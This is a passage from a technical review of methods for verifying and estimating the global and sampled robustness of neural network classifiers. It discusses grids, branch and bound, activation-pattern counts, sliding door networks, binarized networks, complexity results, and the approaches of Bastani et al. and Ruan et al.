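For scores, one grid can be enough. A straight line between two inputs less than one box-width apart on each axis crosses at most one grid plane per axis, so in five dimensions it passes through at most six boxes. If an output varies by at most ε within each box, it can change by at most 6ε along the line. This bound holds for every such pair without extra grids, but it is up to six times looser. For the MathWorks run, it would be about 1.2 million. MathWorks leaves users to decide whether even 206,000 is small enough.

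### Splitting only where necessary

A fixed grid divides the easy parts of the domain as finely as the difficult ones. Branch and bound, the strategy behind the leading complete verifiers, splits a region only when it cannot reach a verdict on the region as a whole. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* describes the loop. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved problems and searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it takes a problem from the list and computes a lower bound on how far the expected label's score exceeds every other label's. If the bound is positive, the problem is resolved. Otherwise, the verifier splits it in two and adds both parts to the list.

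This saves a lot of work on the example network. Suppose the verifier replaces fixed ReLUs with linear expressions, as in the previous section, and keeps mapping the domain after it finds a counterexample. It first cuts [0, 1] in half and proves that the label is A from 0 to 0.5. It then halves the rest and proves that the label is A from 0.75 to 1. After nine cuts, it has nine proved pieces and one undecided piece, which runs from about 0.6992 to 0.7012 and contains the spike. A fixed grid with intervals this narrow would need 512.

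In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) repeatedly halve a domain to measure how much of it violates a property. For each piece, their exact counter uses a complete verifier to check whether any input violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. If both kinds of input exist, the counter halves the piece. Otherwise the piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and the counter adds up the unsafe pieces.

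With real-number inputs, the procedure would never finish on the example network, because no sequence of halvings lands exactly on the boundary at 0.6995. Marzari and colleagues therefore assume a finite list of inputs, such as all numbers with a fixed number of decimal places. They argue that this loses nothing in practice, since a computer stores a limited number of digits. That seems right at full machine precision, but a coarse list can misstate the share of inputs with a given label. In the example, one input in 11 has label B with one decimal place, one in 101 with two, and one in 1,001 with three, which is close to the true share of one in 1,000.

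The counter was slow even on small networks. Marzari and colleagues tested it on networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. It took 196 to 234 minutes with two inputs and had not finished after 24 hours with five or ten. It also timed out on all five ACAS Xu networks in their main results, although MathWorks' grid took seconds on a network from the same family. The grid stops at boxes of a fixed size and leaves most of them undecided, while the counter has to locate every boundary to the last decimal place.

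Adaptive splitting saves effort only away from boundaries, so following the boundaries can still take many boxes. In d dimensions, a boundary is a surface of dimension d − 1. A grid with k parts per axis has k^(d−1) columns of k boxes each, so a boundary that passes through every column cuts at least k^(d−1) boxes. For ACAS Xu at 12 parts per axis, that would be 20,736 boxes, or a twelfth of the grid. For MNIST at two parts per axis, it would be 2^783 boxes, or half of the grid.

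A verifier can also split on a ReLU instead of an input, with one case where the ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. *Faster Verified Explanations* prefers this for inputs with many dimensions, and Fukuda and colleagues use it for pairs of inputs. It avoids splitting along hundreds of input dimensions, but in the worst case the number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

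### The network's own linear pieces

If a verifier splits on every ReLU, it divides the input space into pieces on which the network is linear, one for each activation pattern (the list of which ReLUs are active). Each piece is convex, so linear programming can decide exactly whether a wrong label occurs there, without relying on bounds that could be too loose.

The example network has four patterns on its domain:

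| Interval | Active ReLUs | h(x) | Label B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.699 | none | 0 | nowhere |
| 0.699 to 0.700 | first | 1000(x − 0.699) | above 0.6995 |
| 0.700 to 0.701 | first and second | 1000(0.701 − x) | below 0.7005 |
| 0.701 to 1 | all three | 0 | nowhere |

Four checks settle the entire domain and locate both boundaries exactly, which neither the grid nor repeated halving could do. This is harder for other networks, which have many more patterns.

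With n ReLUs there are at most 2^n patterns, so three ReLUs allow eight. The example has only four because three switching points cut a line into four parts. The same geometry limits larger networks. Each ReLU in the first layer switches on a flat surface in the input space, and n such surfaces cut a d-dimensional space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. For five inputs and 50 ReLUs, the limit is 2,369,936, far below 2^50, which is about 10^15. Within each piece the first layer is linear, so the second layer's ReLUs also switch on flat surfaces there and can cut the piece again. Repeating this for six layers of 50 ReLUs, as in ACAS Xu, gives a limit of about 10^38 pieces, compared with 10^90 combinations of ReLU states. Neither number is small enough to check one by one.

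With 784 inputs, the formula gives no help for a first layer of up to 784 ReLUs, because the sum then equals 2^n.

These limits are ceilings, and a trained network may have far fewer pieces. Some networks do reach exponential numbers, though, because layers can fold the input space. Two ReLUs are enough to compute

t(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 0.5)

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Feeding the output of t into another copy of t gives two peaks and four linear pieces, and each further copy doubles both. Ten layers with 20 ReLUs in total make 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 ReLUs on one input can make at most 21. The number of ReLUs alone therefore says little about how many pieces a verifier will meet.

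### Networks designed to have fewer patterns

One response is to change the network. *Global Robustness Verification Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes the sliding door network, which replaces ReLU with a function that acts on groups of neurons. In each layer, the function multiplies the values in the first all-positive group, the "active door", by a constant such as 2. It sets the values in the first all-negative group, the "inactive door", to zero and leaves all other groups unchanged.

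Only the positions of the two doors matter, and either door may be missing, so a layer with m groups has m² + m + 1 patterns. One of their networks has two layers of 20 groups, with three neurons per group. It has 421 patterns per layer and 177,241 in total, while a ReLU network with the same 120 neurons could have up to 2^120, or about 10^36. There are more convex regions than patterns, because the requirement that a door be the first of its kind adds either-or conditions that split some patterns into several regions.

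Sliding door networks are somewhat less accurate than ordinary networks of the same size. On MNIST, they classified 95.1% to 95.5% of images correctly, compared with 97.8% to 98.3% for ordinary networks, so their error rate was more than twice as high.

It may also harm robustness, because the output can jump. Suppose the active door contains the values 0.01 and 5, which doubling turns into 0.02 and 10. If the first value drops to −0.01, the group is no longer all positive and its outputs become −0.01 and 5, so a tiny change in the first value halves the second output. Sun and colleagues acknowledge in a proof that later layers change abruptly when a door moves. A network with such jumps cannot have a finite Lipschitz constant, and a label might change without any band of low confidence around the boundary.

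To verify a network, Sun and colleagues start from the rule "label k has the highest score" and work backwards through the layers. For each pattern, they replace every neuron with its linear expression until only inequalities on the input remain. They then build a graph of neighbouring regions and look for two suspicious shapes. One is an island of a label with a radius below a limit chosen by the user. The other is a region that extends into another label's region, so that its own label fills less than a chosen share of the surrounding ball. The example's spike would count as an island, since its radius of 0.0005 is far below the limit of 0.04 they use in one experiment.

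However, this method doesn't fully provide a deterministic guarantee. The inequalities are exact, but Sun and colleagues use random samples to find which regions touch and to estimate each region's radius and volume. If the samples miss the place where a small region joins a larger one, the small region will look isolated. A radius taken from the farthest sample may also be too small. The tests were also small, with one network taking MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels (16 inputs) and another taking two-dimensional artificial data. Sun and colleagues describe the running time as acceptable but give no figures.

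*DeepGlobal* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2022) presents the approach as a framework for global verification. In the abstract of his thesis, *Coverage Testing and Global Verification of Deep Learning Systems*, Sun says that the architecture reduces the complexity of generating the boundary rules to polynomial time. This fits the pattern count only if the number of layers is fixed, because the counts for each layer multiply. Ten layers of 20 groups each would have 421^10 patterns, or about 10^26.

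*Using Z3 for Formal Modeling and Verification of FNN Global Robustness* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2023) translates DeepGlobal into queries for Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver. For each query, which fixes one activation pattern and two labels, Z3 searches for an input at which those labels tie for the highest score. The input must also lie near a typical image of its class, produced by an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them). This requirement excludes meaningless noise, but the search no longer covers the whole domain.

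Zhang and colleagues ran it on full-size MNIST images and on FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, and obtained examples of boundary inputs for every class. These examples are useful for finding weak spots, but they do not prove global robustness. When a query reached its time limit, they moved on to another pair of labels, so some queries may have remained undecided. They do not report running times or network sizes.

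### Binarized networks

For some networks, a verifier can handle enormous numbers of inputs together. In a binarized network, the weights and the signals between layers are all +1 or −1. If the input values are too, a network with 784 of them has 2^784 possible inputs, which is as many as the boxes in the coarsest MNIST grid and far too many to list. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) avoids listing them by using binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram tests one input value at a time, has a branch for each result, and merges branches that lead to the same remaining tests.

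Merging works well for a single neuron in such a network. The neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least k of its n inputs have the same sign as their weights. The diagram therefore only has to track how many inputs have matched so far, not which ones, and this takes about k(n − k) nodes. With n = 784 and k = 392, about 154,000 nodes represent the neuron's output on all 10^236 possible inputs.

Combining the neurons is difficult because the diagram for a whole network can become much larger. BDD4BNN handled networks with up to four internal blocks, 200 hidden neurons and 784 inputs, while an earlier method based on decision diagrams was limited to networks with around 64 inputs and five hidden neurons. BDD4BNN also counted adversarial examples exactly, between 5 and 1,340 times faster than a method that approximates the count with a logic solver.

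BDD4BNN builds its diagrams for an input region that the user chooses, so these figures do not mean that it covered all 2^784 inputs of its largest networks. Much of the analysis concerns local robustness. The results also apply only to the binarized network. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network can lose a property when its numbers are rounded to fewer bits, so the original network needs its own proof.

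BDD4BNN shows that having too many boxes to check one at a time does not prove that full coverage is impossible, because a method that exploits the network's structure may need far fewer steps.

### The complexity of checking and counting

Complexity theory gives a more general reason to expect difficulty. Deciding whether any input in a given region produces an output with a given property, such as a wrong label, is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Marzari and colleagues take this result from the Reluplex paper. Running the network is a quick way to check a proposed counterexample, but finding one is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such problems in polynomial time.

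A proof of safety must show that no counterexample exists. No single input can prove this, and no known kind of short, easily checked certificate works for every network.

The result applies to a single region, which may be the whole domain. Dividing the domain replaces one hard query with many that are usually easier, because more ReLUs are fixed in each, but it does not avoid the worst case. Division saves time overall only if the time per query falls faster than the number of queries grows.

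NP-completeness also describes the worst network of each size, so it does not show that a particular trained network is hard to verify.

Counting the violating inputs is harder still. Marzari and colleagues prove that it is #P-complete when the set of inputs is finite. The class #P contains the problems of counting solutions that can each be checked quickly. A #P-complete problem is in this class and is also #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class. This does not follow automatically from NP-completeness, so they take the Reluplex paper's translation of logic puzzles into networks and show that each solution of a puzzle corresponds to exactly one violating input. A fast way to count violating inputs would therefore also count the puzzle's solutions quickly. Because exact counting is so slow, they also offer a randomised method with a statistical guarantee on its result.

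### When full coverage is practical

Full coverage is most realistic for networks with only a few inputs. A billion boxes, which would take about 19 hours at the speed of the MathWorks run, allow 63 parts per axis for five inputs but only about eight for ten. For 30 inputs, a billion boxes are not quite enough to cut every axis in half. Adaptive splitting can reduce the number of boxes needed, especially if some inputs hardly affect the label, because the verifier then rarely needs to split along them.

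Having few inputs also limits the number of linear pieces. If the number of inputs and layers is fixed, the maximum number of pieces grows only polynomially as the layers get wider. With one layer and five inputs, doubling the number of ReLUs multiplies the maximum by roughly 32. With 784 inputs, each additional ReLU in the first layer can double the maximum, up to 784 ReLUs.

Another advantage of networks with few inputs is that their domain often has a clear meaning. Each ACAS Xu input is a physical quantity with a known range, and almost any combination of the five values describes a conceivable encounter between two aircraft. For image classifiers, most combinations of pixel values are noise, which is hard to exclude from the domain. Sun points out in his thesis abstract that if simple constraints could define the images that belong to a class, nobody would need a neural network to recognise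 them.

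## How Bastani et al. estimate robustness from sampled inputs

Dividing the whole domain of an image classifier into regions takes far too long, but measuring the safe radius at a few thousand images may be feasible. Bastani et al. do this and summarise the results in two statistics. The total running time is the number of images multiplied by the time per image.

Bastani et al. also wanted to fix a flaw in how researchers tested defences. A typical study used an attack to find adversarial examples, added them to the training data, retrained the network, and ran the same attack again. If the attack found fewer examples, the researchers concluded that the network had become more robust. However, the network might only have learned to resist that one attack, and a different attack might succeed as often as before.

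### Adversarial frequency and severity

Suppose that inputs x come from some distribution, and that no change of size δ or less should alter a label. The adversarial frequency is the probability that an input's safe radius is δ or less. The adversarial severity is the average safe radius of those inputs:

φ(δ) = Pr[ρ(x) ≤ δ]

μ(δ) = E[ρ(x) | ρ(x) ≤ δ]

Bastani et al. estimate frequency and severity by computing ρ(x) for every input in a sample, in their case the test set. The estimated frequency is the share of inputs with ρ(x) ≤ δ, and the estimated severity is the mean of ρ(x) over those inputs. They measure distance in L∞ and set δ to 20 pixel levels on the scale from 0 to 255.

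Suppose one image in a sample of 100 has a safe radius of 5 levels, three have a radius of 19, and the rest have radii above 20. The frequency is 4% and the severity is (5 + 3·19)/4 = 15.5 levels. The name "severity" is a little confusing, because a lower number means worse failures.

A reviewer of Bastani et al. objected that severity can look worse when a network improves. If retraining raises the three radii of 19 to 21, no image is worse off and the frequency drops to 1%, but the severity drops from 15.5 to 5. The reviewer suggested averaging over all images and counting robust ones as zero, but that average also falls, from 0.62 to 0.05. Averaging the shortfall δ − ρ(x), with zero for robust images, would work better because a lower shortfall is an improvement, and here it falls from 0.18 to 0.15.

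Bastani and colleagues consider frequency the more important statistic and use severity mainly to compare networks with similar frequencies. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) gives the same advice and lists both as measures of global robustness. The figures mean little without the network's accuracy, because a network that labels every image "7" has an adversarial frequency of zero.

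### The exact problem

Bastani and colleagues write the search for the safe radius ρ(x₀) of an image x₀ as a set of constraints, with variables for the input x and the output of every layer:

- Each weighted sum gives a linear equation.
- Each ReLU with input u and output v gives a choice between two cases: (u < 0 and v = 0) or (u ≥ 0 and v = u).
- For x to get label l, the score of l must be at least as high as every other score.
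- No pixel of x may differ from x₀ by more than t.

The smallest t that satisfies the constraints is the distance to the nearest input with label l. Repeating this for every label other than x₀'s and taking the smallest result gives ρ(x₀) exactly.

Without the word "or", this would be a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. The solutions to a set of linear constraints form a convex set, which means that every point on the line segment between two solutions is also a solution. Joining constraints with "or" can make the set non-convex. For example, (0, −2) and (−2, 0) both satisfy "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0", but their midpoint, (−1, −1), does not. A solver could try each combination of cases as a separate linear program, but n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations.

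### Searching one linear piece

Bastani and colleagues avoid choosing between the two cases of each ReLU by running the network on x₀ and keeping only the case that holds there. The remaining constraints describe the linear piece that contains x₀, so the search becomes a single linear program for each label. They call this a convex restriction. Incomplete verifiers usually use a convex relaxation instead, which enlarges the set of solutions until it is convex. The enlarged set may include outputs the network cannot produce, so a relaxation gives a lower bound on the safe radius. The restriction gives an upper bound because it leaves out inputs that the network can receive.

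Bastani et al. chose this linear piece because earlier work had attributed adversarial examples to the linear behaviour of networks. The reviewers were not fully convinced. One pointed out that a network can behave almost linearly over a much larger area than the piece on which it is exactly linear. Another noted that adversarial examples closer to the input could lie outside the piece.

The second shortcut is to search only for the label with the second-highest score at x₀. This can also miss the nearest change. Suppose the network labels an image "3", with the score for "8" one point lower and the score for "5" 1.1 points lower. If each level of change can close the gap to "8" by at most 0.1 points and the gap to "5" by up to 0.2, then closing the gap to "8" takes at least 10 levels, while closing the gap to "5" may take only 5.5. The method searches only for "8", so it reports at least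 10.

The third shortcut saves time without affecting the answer. A network with thousands of ReLUs produces thousands of inequalities, most of which do not influence the solution. The method first solves the program with only the equations, then adds any inequalities the solution violates and solves again, repeating until none are violated. Adding constraints cannot reduce the minimum distance, so the first solution that satisfies all the inequalities is also optimal for the full program. On MNIST, this cut the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

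### Why the estimate can overstate robustness

Every solution of the linear program is an input to which the network gives a different label (or a tie), so the estimated radius is never below the true one. On any given sample, the estimated frequency is therefore never above the value that exact radii would give. Like an attack, the method can miss fragile inputs but cannot report a robust input as fragile.

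The error can be large. In the example network, the input 0.5 lies in the piece from 0 to 0.699, where h is zero and every input has label A. The linear program therefore has no solution, and the estimated radius is infinite, but the true distance to label B is 0.1995. The input 0.6992 lies in the piece from 0.699 to 0.700, which contains the boundary at 0.6995, so the program returns the correct distance of 0.0003.

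Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed on [0, 1] and δ is 0.001. The fragile inputs are those between 0.6985 and 0.7015, so the true frequency is 0.3%. The linear program succeeds only between 0.699 and 0.701, so the estimated frequency is 0.2%. It misses a third of the fragile inputs because they lie just outside the two pieces that contain a boundary.

The severity estimate can be too high or too low. Overestimated radii raise the average, but an input whose estimated radius exceeds δ drops out of the average, which can lower it. In this example, the true severity is about 0.00042 and the estimate is 0.00025, so the fragile inputs look worse than they are.

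Pixels take whole-number values, and Bastani and colleagues report that rounding a solution often restores the original label. When they generated examples for training, they required the new label to win by at least 3.0 points.

### Results on MNIST

The main test used LeNet, a small image network that classified 99.08% of the MNIST test images correctly. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues also ran an earlier attack by Szegedy and colleagues, which uses the general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS to look for a small change that produces the wrong label. They then fine-tuned LeNet for two rounds on adversarial examples from either their own method or this earlier attack.

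| Version of LeNet | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by linear program | Severity by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% | 12.4 levels |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% | 12.4 levels |
| Fine-tuned on linear-program examples | 1.12% | 5.03% | 11.7 levels |

For the original LeNet, the linear program found adversarial examples for 715 of the 10,000 test images, and L-BFGS found them for 132. A third attack, which takes one step of fixed size in a direction computed from the gradient, found them for only one image, so LeNet would look almost perfectly robust if judged by that attack alone.

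The second row shows the flaw in the usual way of testing defences. Fine-tuning on examples found by L-BFGS reduced the frequency by 25% when measured with L-BFGS, but by only 2.5% when measured with the linear program. Most of the apparent gain probably came from the network overfitting to L-BFGS.

The third row looks better, with a reduction of 30% by the linear program and 15% by L-BFGS. However, another reviewer pointed out that Bastani and colleagues still measured robustness with their own algorithm. The 30% figure has the same weakness as the studies they criticise, so the 15% from the attack that did not supply the training examples is stronger evidence. (Severity went from 12.4 to 11.7, which looks like a deterioration. The average shortfall, though, fell from 0.54 to 0.42 levels per image.)

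The same reviewer asked why finding more adversarial examples makes an estimate less biased. If the examples are valid, neither method can count a robust image as fragile, so the higher count must be closer to the truth. Rounding makes their validity slightly uncertain. The comparison may also be unfair to L-BFGS, which Bastani and colleagues required to meet a margin of 0.15 points. It is unclear from the paper whether they applied this requirement to the measurements as well as to training.

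### CIFAR-10 and the cost of a test set

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network-in-network model tested on it had an accuracy of 91.31% and an adversarial frequency of 61.5%. The severity was 2.82 levels, so the changes were on average much smaller than the threshold of 20. Fine-tuning barely helped, as the frequency fell to 59.6% and the severity rose to 3.88 levels, while accuracy dropped to 90.35%.

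This result is more conclusive than the one for LeNet because, rounding aside, the method can only underestimate the share of fragile images. If it finds a label change near 61.5% of the images, at least that many are fragile, whereas a low frequency could simply mean that the search failed.

Each CIFAR-10 image took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor. For a test set of 10,000 images, the reported times imply the following totals:

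| Method | Time per image | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, constraints added as needed | about 1.5 seconds | 4.2 hours |
| MNIST, all constraints at once | over 2 minutes | over 13.9 days |
| CIFAR-10, constraints added as needed | 10–15 seconds | 28–42 hours |

Searching for all nine wrong labels would take up to nine times as long, or about 38 hours for MNIST. Several computers can share the work, because each image is a separate problem.

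### Two gaps in the evidence

The adversarial frequency is a property of the whole input distribution, but the 7.15% for LeNet was measured on a sample of images, so the two may differ. The linear program may also miss a nearer label change at an image, and any such error makes the network look more robust than it is.

The estimate can also be wrong because the 10,000 test images are only a sample of the population. It may be too high or too low, since the test set may happen to contain unusually many or few fragile images. If the images are independent draws, a confidence interval can account for this error, and for a measured share of 7.15% it would extend about half a percentage point either side. The error at each image seems to matter more here, because two methods produced 1.32% and 7.15% from the same images. Even with both errors removed, the result would be the true frequency of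 fragile inputs, which would not prove that any particular untested input is robust.

### What exact verifiers have changed

Exact verifiers can now close the first gap for some networks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an early attempt that used Reluplex to search for the nearest adversarial examples to ten MNIST images, though some of the searches timed out.

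Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, went much further. They keep both cases of each ReLU and use a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, to choose between them. If the ReLU's input u lies between known bounds L and U, its output v must satisfy

v ≥ 0, v ≥ u, v ≤ U·a, v ≤ u − L·(1 − a)

If a = 0, then v = 0, and if a = 1, then v = u. A ReLU doesn't need this variable if its bounds show that it is always active or always inactive.

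Tjeng and colleagues determined whether one MNIST network was robust on each of the 10,000 test images at a threshold of 0.1 (25.5 pixel levels). It was not robust on 4.38% of them. PGD, a strong attack that takes repeated gradient steps, found adversarial examples for 4.11%, missing 27 images. The verifier took 3.52 seconds per image, or about 10 hours in total on eight processors. That is only a little over twice as long per image as the 2016 approximation took on LeNet, although the networks and computers were different.

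Their 4.38% includes the 1.89% of images that the network misclassified without any change, so it is not quite an adversarial frequency. The remaining 2.49% were correctly labelled images whose label could change. Bastani et al.'s adversarial frequency would also count any misclassified image with a label change nearby, so it must lie between 2.49% and 4.38%.

This speed depended on how the network had been trained. Tjeng and colleagues used a network trained for provable robustness, and near a typical image only 121 of its 4,804 ReLUs could switch. A network with the same architecture, trained on adversarial examples instead, had 546 such ReLUs, and verifying it took 136 seconds per image. The verifier hit its time limit on some images for this network, so it could only bound the share of non-robust images between 4.21% and 7.21%.

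*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) gives another exact method, which extends the search of a single piece to the pieces around it. It first lists the faces of the piece that contains the input, with their distances from the input. It then crosses the nearest face, adds the faces of the piece behind it to the list, and repeats until the nearest face on the list is a decision boundary. For the input 0.5 in the example network, the first face is at 0.699, so the safe radius is at least 0.199. The next piece contains the decision boundary at 0.6995, so the second step gives the exact radius, 0.1995. Stopping early still gives a valid lower bound on the radius, which the linear program of Bastani and colleagues cannot provide. In the worst case, the number of pieces to visit grows exponentially.

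Exact distances can also be used to measure how far an attack's result is from the minimum. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, made this comparison for 50 MNIST images and two small networks, using L2 distance. On one network, the changes found by L-BFGS were on average 27% larger than necessary, and the worst was 2.29 times the minimum. Their own attack looks for the smallest change on up to 1,531 linear pieces per image, most of them chosen at random, and it found the minimum for all 50 images on both networks. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) later found, in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, that established attacks also made larger networks look more robust than they were.

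For many networks, attacks and proofs together give only a range for the share of robust inputs. In an MNIST example from *Cascading Robustness Verification*, at most 48% of inputs could be robust, and a combination of two incomplete verifiers proved 36% robust, leaving 12% undecided.

The undecided inputs are probably not a random selection. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one was only just within the threshold. Verifiers seem to have similar trouble proving an input safe when the nearest adversarial example is just outside it. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses boxes known to be safe as test cases, and a box whose edge is closer to a decision boundary leaves less margin for a proof. Inputs whose safe radius is close to δ are therefore hard for both PGD and verifiers,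 and a small error in their radius is enough to change the measured frequency.

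## How Ruan et al. bound robustness over a test set

The linear program of Bastani et al. gives only an upper bound on each safe radius. Ruan and colleagues also wanted lower bounds, so their method computes both for every image in a test set and narrows the gap until they meet. They released it as a preprint in 2018 and published a shorter conference version in 2019. Both titles include the phrase "provable guarantees", but the experiments did not check the conditions on which these guarantees depend.

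### Counting changed pixels

Ruan and colleagues measure distance in L0, which the 2019 title calls the Hamming distance. Only the number of changed pixels matters, so each of them can take any brightness. Their measure of global robustness, the average safe radius over a test set T, is then:

R(T) = (1/|T|) · Σ ρ(x), summed over the images x in T

Ruan et al. suggest that L0 is a good way to model physical attacks that alter a small part of an object, such as a sticker on a street sign. They also cite an experiment with 349 people, nearly all of whom still recognised images when fewer than 5.61% of the pixels were distorted. That is 44 pixels in an MNIST image, so a network as tolerant as these people would need a safe radius of about 44, which is far more than the method can check.

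### From subsets of pixels to bounds

The algorithm starts with t = 1 and goes through these steps for each image:

1. List every subset of t pixels.
2. For each subset, try every combination of a few brightness values for those pixels and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Record the combination that most reduces the network's confidence in the original label.
3. Sort the subsets by this drop in confidence.
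4. Run the network's label check on the image with the largest drop. If it keeps the original label, the lower bound becomes t. If it has a new label, the search ends, because changing t − 1 pixels was not enough.
5. Apply the recorded changes one after another, largest drop first, until the label changes. The number of changed pixels is an upper bound.
6. Undo any changes that turn out to be unnecessary, which tightens the upper bound.

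The algorithm then increases t by one and repeats the steps.

Suppose an image has four pixels, and changing any one of them does not change the label. The lower bound is 1. Changing pixel 1 reduces confidence the most, followed by pixels 2, 3 and 4. If the label changes once the algorithm has altered pixels 1, 2 and 3, the upper bound is 3. The algorithm then restores pixel 2, and the new label remains, so the upper bound falls to 2. If the one-pixel search missed nothing, the nearest image with a different label is exactly two pixels away.

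Ruan and colleagues call the method "anytime" because a user can stop it after any round and still have a lower and an upper bound. Their estimate is the midpoint of the two bounds, so its error is at most half the gap between them. For a test set, they average each bound over all images.

Ruan et al. are not quite consistent about what the radius counts. In one definition it is the largest number of pixels that can change safely, and in another it is the number needed to change the label, which is one more. This difference matters because the average radii are only about two pixels, though it would hardly matter with other distances. An example from their experiments with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, suggests that the reported figures count the pixels needed to change the label.

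### The work for one image

Ruan and colleagues used a grid spacing of 0.25 in their main experiments, which gives four brightness values per pixel. For an image with n pixels, each round therefore takes C(n, t) · 4^t evaluations of the network:

| Changed pixels (t) | Subsets of a 784-pixel image | Evaluations, 784 pixels | Evaluations, 196 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 3,136 | 784 |
| 2 | 306,936 | 4.9 million | 305,760 |
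| 3 | 80 million | 5.1 billion | 79 million |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 2.5 × 10^15 | 2.3 × 10^12 |

This needs much less computation than a grid over the full domain, because only a few pixels vary at a time. But for a full-size MNIST image, the third round takes about a thousand times as many evaluations as the second.

The evaluations are independent, so a graphics processor (GPU) can run many at once. Ruan and colleagues put all the altered images in one large array, pass it through the network in what they describe as a single query, and then regroup the outputs by image and subset. Even so, at t = 2 the altered versions of one MNIST image contain 3.9 billion pixel values, or about 15 gigabytes at four bytes each, and their computer had 16 gigabytes of memory. In their attack experiments, the GPU made the computation 38 times faster on MNIST and 93 times faster on CIFAR-10.

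### Results on MNIST and ImageNet

Ruan and colleagues first tested a small network on 5,300 MNIST images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. The estimated global robustness was 1.97 pixels after the first round and 2.1 after the third. The first round took less than 0.1 seconds per image, so they suggest the method could run in real time.

The values 1.97 and 2.1 differ by less than 7%, but the first-round estimates were not necessarily accurate for individual images, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. In one difficult case, the bounds after the first round were 1 and 27, so the midpoint was 14. The second round reduced the gap from 26 pixels to 1 and the midpoint to 3 or less. (Ruan and colleagues call the 26 the "uncertainty radius", although they define that as half the gap, which would be 13.) The 2.1 also comes from the same algorithm, so it is not an independent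 check.

Ruan et al. tested 2,400 full-size MNIST images on a network with tens of thousands of hidden neurons, and stopped at t = 2. They report tight estimates for most of these images.

The upper bounds can also serve as an attack. On 1,000 test images, Ruan and colleagues compared the first round, with a coarser spacing of 0.5, against several existing L0 attacks. On CIFAR-10 it changed 2.62 pixels on average, the fewest of any method tested. On MNIST it did about as well as the optimisation-based C&W attack and ran 100 times faster.

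The ImageNet results are less informative. Ruan and colleagues used this large collection of photographs to compare five well-known networks, with t = 1 and a spacing of 0.3. The settings list 20 random images, but the comparison uses only one. For that image, changing two pixels was enough to fool AlexNet, while the reported robustness of VGG-16 was 15. A one-round search can't raise the lower bound above 1, so the true value for VGG-16 could be much smaller. The heading in the 2019 version describes these results as local. A second round would take a lot of computation, since a 224 × 224 photograph has about 1.3 billion pairs of pixels.

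### What the grid can miss

An upper bound from this method is reliable because the algorithm has found an actual image with a different label. A lower bound is a claim about every image with at most t changed pixels, but the algorithm tries only four values for each of those pixels. The claim therefore also depends on the network's output for the values in between.

Ruan and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the network has a Lipschitz constant K. If every possible value lies within half a grid spacing of one that the algorithm tries, then, measured in L∞,

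|lowest confidence on the grid − true lowest confidence| ≤ K · ε/2

where ε is the spacing. (With four values and a spacing of 0.25, the values have to be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 for this to hold over the whole range from 0 to 1.) The theorem allows other distances, but L0 would make no sense here. Brightness values of 0.7 and 0.70001 count as one changed pixel, just like 0 and 1, so a finer grid would not reduce the error.

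The theorem limits the drop in confidence that the grid search can miss. To prove that the label stays the same, the original label must also lead every other label by more than the lead could shrink between grid values. Suppose the smallest lead on the grid is 0.3 and one pixel can change it by at most 2 per unit of brightness. Between grid values, the lead can then fall by at most 2 · 0.125 = 0.25, so the label is safe. If the pixel can change the lead by 3 per unit, the lead can fall by 0.375, and the search does not prove that the label is safe. Changing two pixels at once can double the fall, so larger subsets need a larger lead or a finer grid.

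Wu, Wicker, Ruan and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, state this condition explicitly for a related grid search. They require the lead at every grid point to be at least the sum of the two labels' Lipschitz constants, multiplied by half the diameter of a grid cell. They say a tight Lipschitz constant is difficult to estimate, so they assume one exists and choose the grid spacing directly.

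The 2019 paper by Ruan and colleagues refers to the grid theorem in the longer version but does not compute K for any tested network. Without K, nobody can tell whether a spacing of 0.25 was fine enough, so the reported lower bounds are unproven estimates. The spacing may have been fine enough for many images, since a single pixel often has little influence on an MNIST network.

The search fails on the example network because all four grid values have label A, so the grid misses label B. Since the network has only one input, the first round already covers every dimension of the domain, and the algorithm would wrongly report that changing the input can never change the label. With K = 1000, the possible error is 1000 · 0.125 = 125, far more than label A's lead, which is at most 0.5. Only a grid with a spacing below 0.001 is guaranteed to have a point in the spike. With 1,000 values per pixel,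 checking all pairs in an MNIST image would take 307 billion evaluations, compared with 4.9 million for four values per pixel.

### A problem with the ranking

The lower bound has another weakness, which a finer grid would not fix. In step 4, the algorithm checks the label only for the image with the largest drop in confidence. Ruan and colleagues assume in their proof that if any subset can change the label, the one with the largest drop will change it too, but this is not always true with three or more labels.

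Suppose the network gives an image these confidences, and changing either of two pixels has the following effects:

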